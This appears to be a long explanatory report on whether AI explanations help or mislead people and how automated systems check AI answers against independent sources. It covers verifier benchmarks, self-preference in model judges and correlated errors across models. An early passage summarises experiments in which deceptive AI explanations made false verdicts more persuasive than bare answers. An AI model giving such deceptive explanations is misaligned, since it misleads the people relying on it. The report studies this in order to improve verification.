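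Deceptive explanations strengthened belief in false headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more than deceptive verdicts alone did. This comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, because nothing else differs. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, but that result is harder to interpret, because people who already rate a true headline as probably true have less room to raise their rating. Neither a tendency to think reflectively nor level of trust in AI reliably protected people from being misled.

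Bad logic did weaken the effect. Danry and colleagues distinguish explanations that would support the verdict if their premises were true from those that only appear to support it. Readers found the second kind less credible. This fits the finding about Theta's contradictions, since in both cases a reader could find the flaw in the text without knowing any more about the subject. But if a valid argument rests on an invented statistic, a reader would need to check the statistic to detect the problem.

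### When an explanation helps people catch an error

In one recent experiment, explanations helped people correct a model's wrong answers, contrary to the usual pattern. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. When the answer was wrong, people who saw only the answer rejected it and chose the correct option 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for people who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanation. Agreement with right answers also rose, from 62.5% to 89.2%.

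People with explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly. They were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%, and they also did better than a group that read explanations written by human experts. Still, they left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

The same researchers had found no such benefit with visual puzzles that ask people to complete a pattern of shapes. In one version, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation. In a second version, with 20 people per group, those who read written explanations recovered from only 16.2% of wrong answers,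 the lowest rate of any group with AI help, though the differences between groups narrowly missed significance.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the first draft of the paper built its title around a "Persuasion Paradox", and that the August revision dropped the phrase and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere. The revision fits the data better, because the logic questions and the visual puzzles came with similarly fluent text, but people used it well in only one of the two tasks.

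The most likely reason is the effort of checking. If an explanation of a logic question says that an argument mistakes correlation for cause, the reader can check the argument for that mistake. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, and the reader must turn the words back into shapes before checking it. SmarterArticles connects this with five earlier studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they could gain from it. People's overreliance on the AI changed when the researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation or the money at stake. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos gives the example of an earlier reading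 task in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the reading, and people accepted the AI's decision.

The idea explains much of the evidence. People could notice Theta's contradiction about Brazil by doing one rough division, and contradictory explanations reduced overreliance. Checking a consistent explanation required opening a web page, which most people never did. In the income and student tasks, participants could see the personal details, but those details weren't enough to determine the right answer. Even if an explanation was correct that a student had never failed a class and wanted to go to university, the student might still fail.

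How people were paid probably also explains some of the difference in results. Cohen and colleagues paid people according to how many questions they got right, while Kim and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues paid a flat fee. But payment can't explain all of the difference, because people solving the visual puzzles also earned more for correct answers.

Knowledge can also make checking easier. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw an explanation. Physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgment. Explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the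 answer alone, but did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The explanations often cited ambiguous skin features that physicians could look for in the photograph but laypeople could not easily assess.

Expertise did not help in the same way at MIT Solve, where the early analysis found similar effects for experts and non-experts. A likely reason is that experts can use a photograph to disprove a claim about a lesion, but can't use an application to disprove the opinion that an idea lacks promise.

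### What the experiments have in common

The studies gave people different tasks and measured the results differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The table shows the effect of adding an explanation to an AI's answer.

| Study | Task | What readers could check the explanation against | Effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Hard trivia | The explanation itself, or sources if provided | More agreement with right and wrong answers |
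| Wright, on MIT Solve | Screening proposals | The application | More wrong rejections, no better decisions |
| Marusich and colleagues | Predicting income or exam results | A table of personal details | More reliance, no change in accuracy |
| Danry and colleagues | Judging headlines and trivia | The explanation's own logic | False verdicts changed beliefs more |
| DHInsights, on laypeople | Diagnosing skin conditions | A photograph they could not easily interpret | Larger gains from right answers, larger losses from wrong ones |
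| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | Completing patterns | The puzzle, with effort | More confidence, no gain in accuracy |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | LSAT reasoning | The passage | More errors caught, higher accuracy |

Most of these comparisons use an AI answer without an explanation as the baseline, and that answer causes much of the harm by itself. In the skin study, the wrong answer alone accounted for about two thirds of laypeople's total loss of accuracy. In the trivia experiment, people accepted 78.2% of false answers before any explanation was given. Removing explanations would therefore leave most overreliance in place, at least on tasks like these.

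The studies also measure different outcomes. Agreement with a wrong answer doesn't prove that the AI caused it, because some people would have made the same mistake alone. Danry's participants gave their own rating first, which avoids this problem, but Theta's users did not. Recovery is a stricter measure than disagreement, because a person answering a question with five options can reject the AI's wrong answer and still fail by choosing another wrong one. The 47.5% recovery rate for logic questions is therefore not directly comparable with the 17.2% of Theta's users who got a two-option question right after reading an explanation of the wrong answer.

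Explanations made people more likely to accept false answers in the trivia, headline and skin studies, and probably in the income and student tasks. Kim and colleagues cite a smaller fact-checking study by Si and colleagues that found the same effect. Explanations also tended to raise confidence more than accuracy, although Marusich and colleagues found no clear effect on how well confidence matched accuracy. Three studies (on trivia, headlines and fact-checking) found that visible inconsistencies or bad logic made false explanations less persuasive. This protection could weaken as models improve, because their false explanations would contain fewer contradictions for people to notice.

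Other claims rest on a single experiment. Only the MIT Solve study shows that explained rejections are more persuasive than explained approvals, and it used one model in one competition. Only Danry's study shows that deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones, and only Marusich's suggests that extreme persuasion backfires. The large benefit for logic questions comes from one experiment with 20 people in each group. The maze studies and the physicians' better-judged confidence make it believable, but when Cohen and colleagues moved from puzzles to logic, they also changed the model and the style of explanation. An experiment that kept the model and wording fixed and varied only how easily readers could check the explanation would better test whether that made the difference.

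## How is an answer checked against independent sources?

Readers often miss the error in a false answer, whether or not it comes with an explanation, so someone or something else has to compare the answer with outside evidence. Most automated checking systems do this in five steps. They split the answer into claims, reword each claim so it makes sense on its own, search for evidence, judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and then pass, flag, rewrite or withhold the answer. Language models now do most of this work, including the judging.

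### The answer about Brazil, step by step

Claim decomposition splits an answer into statements that a verifier can check one at a time. The chatbot's false answer about Brazil, together with its explanation, contains six:

1. More than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.
2. Brazil is the largest country in South America.
3. Brazil covers nearly half of the continent's land.
4. Brazil has more than 200 million inhabitants.
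5. Colombia is the continent's second most populous country.
6. Brazil has about four times as many inhabitants as Colombia.

Whole sentences are often too large to check, because one sentence can contain both true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found both in 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies of real people. A checker can split sentences into smaller claims, but there is no obvious point at which to stop. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York. The sentence contains two claims, but a program could keep splitting it until it reached "California exists".

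Splitting can also change what a claim means. If a program shortened "more than two thirds" to "a large share", the false claim about Brazil would become true. The system in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) therefore keeps negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". It also hides the evidence from the model that splits the answer, so the evidence cannot influence how the model words the claims.

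The second step is to rewrite each claim so that it can be understood on its own, which researchers call decontextualisation. "It has more than 200 million inhabitants" is useless as a search query until someone replaces "it" with "Brazil". Metropolitansky and Larson give a less obvious example, in which John Smith supports government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. A program might extract the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", find that he opposes them in healthcare, and mark a true sentence as false. They propose also writing the fullest possible version of the claim and checking both. If the verdicts match, the missing context usually did no harm.

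Some sentences are too ambiguous to check. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. Metropolitansky and Larson's program, Claimify, skips such a sentence if the surrounding text doesn't make the meaning clear. This avoids checking the wrong claim, but a user who sees no warning may assume that the sentence passed.

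The third step is to find evidence. For the first claim, the verifier needs either the populations of Brazil and South America or a page that gives Brazil's share directly. Statistics Times' *Demographics of Brazil* (2026) gives 213.56 million people and a share of 48.5%. For the continent, Statistics Times' *south america population* (2025) gives 439.9 million in March 2026, and *Projections by continent* (2024), from the French demographic research institute INED, gives 438 million in 2025. All three pages use the same United Nations projections, so they count as one source. Brazil's statistics office, IBGE, makes its own estimates. Its *Population Estimates* gives 213.4 million, and Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil tem 214,2 milhões de habitantes* (2026) reports a newer IBGE figure of 214.2 million.

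In the fourth step, the verifier compares the claim with the evidence. Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or 48%, while two thirds would be about 293 million. Even the highest figure for Brazil and the lowest for the continent give a share of only 49%, so the differences between the sources don't change the result. The evidence contradicts the first claim, and the other five are true.

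Many systems also have a label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Others label both these and contradicted claims "not supported", which hides a difference users would probably care about. Finding nothing about a minor Brazilian politician is much weaker evidence of an error than finding a census that contradicts the answer.

In the fifth step, the system acts on the verdicts. It could put a warning on the first claim, withhold the whole answer, or rewrite it as "No, about 48% of South America's population live in Brazil". *Retromorphic Testing* flags the whole answer if even one claim is unfaithful. This strict rule works well here because the only false claim is the one the user asked about.

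### Factual precision and the early systems

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that researches and corrects text a model has already written. A model writes questions about each part of the text, and Google Search returns five pages per question. For each question, the system keeps the most relevant four-sentence passage. A model then decides whether the text and the passage imply the same answer to the question. If they don't, a model edits the text to agree with the passage.

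In one of the worked examples that Gao and colleagues gave the model, the text said that a sleeping person's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The search found an article giving an average of two hours, so the correction used that figure. But the quoted passage did not mention sleep, so the corrected sentence still went slightly beyond its source.

A system could make any text agree perfectly with a source by replacing the text with a copy of the source. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original text survived, and rejected edits that changed more than 50 characters or more than half of the text. They mostly avoided the term "fact-checking" because the source may be wrong.

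Min and colleagues wanted a score for long answers that are partly right. If an answer *y* contains *n* claims and a chosen source supports *s* of them, its factual precision is

*f*(*y*) = *s*/*n*.

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it doesn't decline to answer. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally.

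The last assumption fails in the Brazil example. The response has a factual precision of 5/6, or 83%, even though its one false claim is the one that answers the question. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so a chatbot that replied only "Brazil has more than 200 million inhabitants" would score 100% without answering the question.

The assumptions suit biographies better, and Min and colleagues used Wikipedia to check what three systems wrote about 183 people. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searched the web before answering, scored 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automated checker that estimated the scores with an error below 2%. They used it on 6,500 more biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

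In 2024 Wei and colleagues extended the method to the open web with SAFE, which splits an answer into facts and checks each one with Google searches. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE makes five searches per fact and agreed with the majority of human annotators about 84% of the time. The same paper introduced BAFE, which relies mainly on Wikipedia and makes one search per fact. BAFE agreed with the annotators more often and cost less than a seventh as much. The paper attributes the difference in agreement partly to Google's short extracts, which often lack context, and to the many duplicates among SAFE's results.

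### Why asking the model again is not an independent check

Having the model check its own work takes fewer resources. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), a model drafted an answer, wrote questions about its claims, answered those questions and revised the draft. In the paper's example, the draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, the model correctly answered Chicago.

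The method worked best when the model could not see its draft while answering the questions. On 56 questions of this kind, 17% of the names that Meta's Llama 65B listed without self-checking were correct. With self-checking, 29% were correct when the model could see the draft and 36% when it could not. Much of the improvement came from listing fewer names. In the better version, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

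Self-checking helps when a model has learned a fact but failed to use it in the draft. Without outside evidence, the model may also confirm a wrong answer, as *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns. *SAGE* (2025) reports an example of this bias in GPT-3.5, which judged 81% of its own answers to a set of questions correct without search results and 64% with them. The answers scored 63% against reference answers.

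Asking the same question many times has a similar limitation. Manakul and colleagues used this method in 2023 to detect false output without consulting any source. It catches some errors, because a model making up a birth date may give a different one each time. But repetition only measures how consistent the answers are. A model that has learned the wrong population for South America can get Brazil's share of it wrong on every run.

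Taking a majority vote can even make errors more likely. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time. The majority of five answers will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the model is wrong 80% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 94% of the time. The person asking can't tell from the votes alone whether the model's mistakes on a question are occasional or systematic.

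### Searching before the answer and checking after it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model writes its answer. This gives the model better material but doesn't check how the model uses it. Gao and colleagues cite studies in which such models added information that was not in the documents, ignored the documents or contradicted them.

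Newer models still make these mistakes. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October leaderboard from the company Vectara, which tests whether models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a higher error rate (12.1%) than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.0%).

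A check made after the answer can search for the specific claims the model made. If a user asks for a boxer's biography, a search made before the answer may return documents about his fights, while the false claim in the answer is the date he became an American citizen. A later check can search for that date. It can also work on any model's text, whether or not the model searched first, but the user has to either wait for the check or see the answer before the check finishes.

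Checkers also differ in what they treat as evidence. Some compare an answer with a fixed document, such as a company's refund policy or a medical report. This tests whether the document supports the answer, so an answer that repeats an error in the document will pass. Others search the open web, which lets them detect such errors but requires them to find good sources and choose between conflicting ones.

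### How well checkers do with a fixed document

LLM-AggreFact, the main public test of fixed-document checking, combines 11 datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a given text. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Random guessing and accepting every claim both score 50%.

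As of mid-November, nimble-v4-max had the best average on the leaderboard, 79.45%. It is one of several "decision models" released in 2026, which return probabilities for set questions instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, scored 79.51% on the test's 29,320 claims, a statistical tie. Both authors are founders of the company that sells GauntletScore.

GauntletScore asks models from different providers about each part of a claim. It starts at even odds that the claim is supported, and each reply shifts the odds by a limited amount. Replies that rest on the same evidence count once, and the system accepts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. It asks its slowest and most expensive model only when the two cheaper ones don't both find the claim supported with high confidence. When both did, the verdict was right 98.7% of the time, but this happened for only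 a fifth of the claims.

On average across the datasets, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. The better of its two cheaper models, used alone, accepted 89.1% and caught 66.6%. The full system was therefore more accurate, but it also rejected more supported claims. On a smaller sample, its most expensive model alone scored about as well as the full system, so the main benefit of the other components may be the record of evidence behind each verdict.

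Accuracy also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On one set of expert questions, GauntletScore and the leading models on the leaderboard all scored around 60%, not far above guessing. On summaries of full-length news articles, GauntletScore led the leaderboard with 76.45%, but caught only 33 of 57 unsupported claims. It got 15 claims right that the cheaper model got wrong. Eight of those depended on reading a summary one sentence at a time, which is some evidence that claim decomposition helps.

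Splitting can also save money. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which checks comments in peer reviews, matched the accuracy of GPT-5.5 judging each comment as a whole, at about half the cost. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that its small specialised checkers cost between a third and a sixth as much as the best commercial models. On long documents they took 34 to 38 seconds per check, against about 50 for the commercial models. That delay would be acceptable for a report read the next day, but not for a live chat.

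### How well checkers do on the open web

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested checkers on long research reports written by AI systems in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, and generates follow-up questions about details in each document. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. The table compares it with other systems, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 621 claims. The last column shows what each would cost for a report with 200 claims.

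| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Cost per claim | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 | $36 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 | $42 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 | $232 |

By the paper's figures, roughly 59% of the test claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored higher than SAFE. Three similar systems also scored below 59%. They judge claims from short search extracts and often reject a claim when they find no matching passage, but the evidence for a research claim may be spread over a whole paper. By contrast, GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every supported claim, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported.

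With the newer GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2%. The comparison may be biased in its favor, because experts decided the correct labels partly by reviewing evidence that DeepFact-Eval had found. The experts needed some help because experts working alone had judged only 60.8% of a set of hidden test claims correctly.

Scores are often lower on other material. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gave models instructions based on the methods of professional fact-checkers and tested them on claims, some of which included images. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.1% for GPT-4o and from 56.4% to 62.9% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the best current models would probably score higher.

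Checking an answer usually costs far more than writing it. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which studied false articles written by language models, estimates that the cheapest models produced an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking one cost more than 20 cents. Web searches made up about two thirds of the cost of checking on average, so cheaper language models would lower only part of the total. This difference in cost helps anyone who wants to publish falsehoods in bulk.

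Researchers already use these methods routinely. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used Gemini 4 Argon to extract outside facts from four models' explanations of whether a human or an AI had written a peer review. Argon then checked 5,477 of the facts with Google Search. It found that 95.9% of the facts it could assess were supported and that 161 were contradicted. The search results were independent evidence, but Argon was not a fully independent verifier because it had written some of the explanations.

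### What products do

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers fixed-document checking in Bedrock, its service for running language models. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check needs a reference source, the user's question and the model's response. It supports summaries, paraphrases and question answering, and one of its two tiers also supports conversations.

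AWS's contextual grounding filter scores a response from 0 to 1 and compares the score with a threshold, according to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*. It can block a response that fails or take no action. A separate score measures the response's relevance to the question. Customers choose the thresholds, according to AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024).

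Suppose an airline sets the grounding threshold at 0.7 and its chatbot's answer about baggage scores 0.6. AWS's filter can block the answer before the customer sees it. Raising the threshold would block more unsupported answers, but also more correct ones. If the airline supplied last year's baggage rules as the reference, an answer that repeated them accurately could score highly and still be wrong. The airline has to choose the threshold and keep the rules up to date.

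GauntletScore's commercial version also searches the web and public records. Hobbs and Hinson describe a downloadable report that lists, for each claim, a verdict such as "Confirmed" or "Leans true", the sources consulted, and the passages that support or contradict it. This is more useful for correcting a document than a single score. But the benchmark tested only the fixed-document part of the system, so the 79.51% result doesn't measure how well the web search works.

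### What a verdict is worth

Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A verifier catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False claims** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **True claims** | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| **Total** | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The verifier flags 170 claims, of which 80 (47%) are false, and passes 830, of which 20 (2.4%) are false. A flagged claim is therefore slightly more likely to be true than false, even though the verifier's balanced accuracy is 85%, higher than any average on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. A pass is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a claim is false from 10% to 2.4%.

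Flags are unreliable here because true claims are so much more common than false ones. Before the check, the odds that a claim is false are 1 to 9. The verifier flags false claims eight times as often as true ones (80% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds by eight:

1/9 × 0.8/0.1 = 8/9.

Odds of 8 to 9 are a probability of 47%. The same verifier's flags would be right 89% of the time if half of the claims were false, but only 14% of the time if 2% were false. GauntletScore starts every claim at even odds, which suits a benchmark that gives true and false claims equal weight but overstates the risk of error in text that is mostly true.

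Hobbs and Hinson's results show this effect. In the largest of the 11 datasets, about 8% of claims were unsupported. GauntletScore caught 90.8% of these and wrongly flagged 15.1% of the supported ones. About 1,150 of its 3,430 flags were therefore correct, or one in three, while fewer than 1% of the claims it passed were unsupported. The same problem affects Argon's 161 contradicted facts. If Argon wrongly marked 2% of true facts as contradicted, those errors would account for more than 100 of the 161.

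A strict rule that flags a whole answer when any one claim is flagged raises more false alarms as answers get longer. If the verifier wrongly flags 10% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent of each other, an answer with ten true claims has a 65% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.9¹⁰). For a biography with 35 true claims, about the average length of ChatGPT's in the FActScore study, the chance is 97%. A rule that worked well for the short answer about Brazil would be useless for a long one unless the verifier made far fewer mistakes.

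The best response to a flag therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Withholding all 170 flagged claims would remove 80 false ones but also 90 true ones. By the earlier reasoning about reliance, this is worthwhile only if showing a false claim is more than 90/80, or about 1.1, times as bad as hiding a true one, which is probably the case for drug doses. Automatic rewriting is riskier because the system might replace some of the 90 true claims with false ones.

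Sending flagged claims to a person often makes more sense. A reviewer who read only the 170 flagged claims could find 80 of the 100 errors with about a sixth of the work. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check citations, similarly finds that checking with language models is useful mainly where errors are common or where people review the flags afterwards.

To check whether numbers in AI-written papers match their sources, *Beyond fabrication* (2026) suggests that a fixed program first certify the numbers it can trace and a language model then sort the rest for human review. On claims not used to tune the program, 51 of the 52 that both the program and the model accepted were traceable, but those 51 were only 54% of all the traceable claims. Among the claims the program could not certify, the model was right only 80% of the time when it judged one traceable, so the paper leaves the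 final decision on those claims to a person.

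## How independent and how accurate are the checks?

The calculation with 1,000 claims assumed that the verifier would catch 80% of the false claims wherever they came from. That assumption fails if the model and the verifier learned from the same mistaken source. A verifier is independent of a model to the extent that the two make different mistakes. A second system can still make the same mistakes as the model, even if a different company built it.

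### How a check loses its independence

The chatbot's false answer about Brazil could get past a verifier in several ways:

- The same model judges its own answer and still has the wrong population for South America.
- Two different models learned the wrong figure from the same web page.
- The verifier finds the figure on a website, but another chatbot wrote the page.
- The chatbot that gave the answer also picks the evidence, and supplies a page about Brazil's population but nothing about the continent's.

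Machine-written pages are a problem for verifiers because they look like independent evidence and cost almost nothing to produce. A verifier can guard against them by tracing a figure back to whoever collected it, such as a census office.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 false claims come from a source that the verifier also uses. The verifier accepts all 50 because they match its source. It still catches 80% of the other 50 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 true claims.

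| | Independent verifier | Verifier that shares a source |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 80 | 40 |
| False claims passed | 20 | 60 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Share of flagged claims that are false | 47% | 31% |
| Share of passed claims that are false | 2.4% | 6.9% |

Since 10% of the claims were false to begin with, a pass now lowers the chance that a claim is false by less than a third, instead of by about three quarters. A benchmark might never show this difference, because if its false claims came from somewhere else, the verifier would still catch 80% of them.

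### Models that judge their own answers

Researchers call a model's tendency to overrate its own output self-preference. It is harder to measure than it sounds, because a model that ranks its own answers first may simply have written the best answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, gets round this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge:

bias = average rank from outside judges − rank from the model's own judge.

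If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is two places. A weak model can therefore show self-preference even if its answers still rank low.

The size of the bias varies widely. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and all of them favoured their own output, though GPT-4o did so relatively little. It also found signs of favouritism between related models, with nine of 12 pairings among models built on Alibaba's Qwen showing a preference for the relative's output. Replacing a judge with a close relative may therefore not remove the bias.

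These tests measured preferences between whole answers, which depend on style as well as truth. They don't show how often a model accepts its own false claims. The *SAGE* result described earlier comes closer to measuring this. GPT-3.5 overrated its own answers when it judged them unaided, and search results removed nearly all of the overrating.

### Different models, same mistakes

The obvious remedy for self-preference is to use another model as the verifier. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models in pairs, using only questions that both models got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another,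 with 349 models and usually more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

If a judge would have given the same wrong answer as the model it is checking, it marks that answer as correct. Each judge that Kim, Garg and colleagues examined therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often by the most for models from its own company.

Choosing a verifier from a different company helps only a little. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about two percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, while a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with more than five points. Google's Text-Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The data predate current models, but if more accurate models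 still share more errors, this agreement has probably grown.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship between accuracy and shared error. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. The share of false claims that both accept is

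*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

A more accurate verifier can help more than a less correlated one. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept only 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%.

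The two correlations in the example are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They studied 15 open models on five sets of claims, and used simple classifiers called probes to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). When the researchers used the models' text answers instead, both models accepted 13.3% of false claims. The claims were fixed, and the researchers note that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another has written.

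A tester can detect some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. The tester asks both models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers. The test missed the rest because both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

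### Why a bigger panel adds little

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to what a verifier does when it compares a claim with evidence. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, their votes carry as much information as

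*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, while its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The judges were unanimous on about a third of the items, so treating unanimous verdicts as settled would have let through many errors.

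Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences that people disagree on, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, and human annotators were much more independent by the same formula (5.8 votes).

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of some 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, treats such failures as a limit on accuracy. If all the models get the same 5% of questions wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time.

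The same paper found failures of this kind when models had to write their own answers to a set of science questions, but almost none when the questions were multiple choice. Luck probably explains some of the difference, since at least one of the 67 models will often guess the right option. Multiple-choice tests may therefore overstate how well models can correct each other's free-form answers.

### Do citations support the sentences they follow?

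Outside evidence can correct an error that every model shares, and many chatbots now attach links to their answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A working link shows only that the source exists. A trial that included only adults might support a sentence about a drug dose and still be a poor basis for treating a child.

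*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated audit of medical answers. It generates medical questions, splits each model's response into statements, downloads the pages the response cites, and checks whether each statement has support in at least one of them. GPT-4 with web search did not invent links, but nearly half of its responses contained at least one statement that none of the cited pages supported.

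A response with ten statements counts as a failure in that figure if one of them lacks support, even though the other nine are supported. An unsupported statement may be true, because the audit only checks whether the cited pages support it. But a true statement with the wrong link is still a problem for patients, who can't confirm it by following the link.

Legal research tools can give false answers even when they draw on curated databases of real cases. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford audited tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found false output in between 17% and 33% of answers, depending on the tool. They counted answers that got the law wrong and answers whose cited source did not support them. Checking only that each cited case existed would have missed both kinds of error.

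Deep research products browse many pages and write a long report with references. In a 2025 audit of these products and AI search engines, Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The medical, legal and deep research audits counted different things, so their figures don't show which field has the worst citations, and the products they tested have since changed. But in every audit, citations failed often enough that a reader could not rely on a citation without checking it.

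### Citations added after the answer

A model can answer from memory and then cite a page that happens to agree, much as it can write a post-hoc explanation, so a citation may not show where the answer came from. Gao and colleagues' RARR openly worked this way, looking for sources only after a model had written its text. Chatbot users usually can't tell whether the answer or the source came first.

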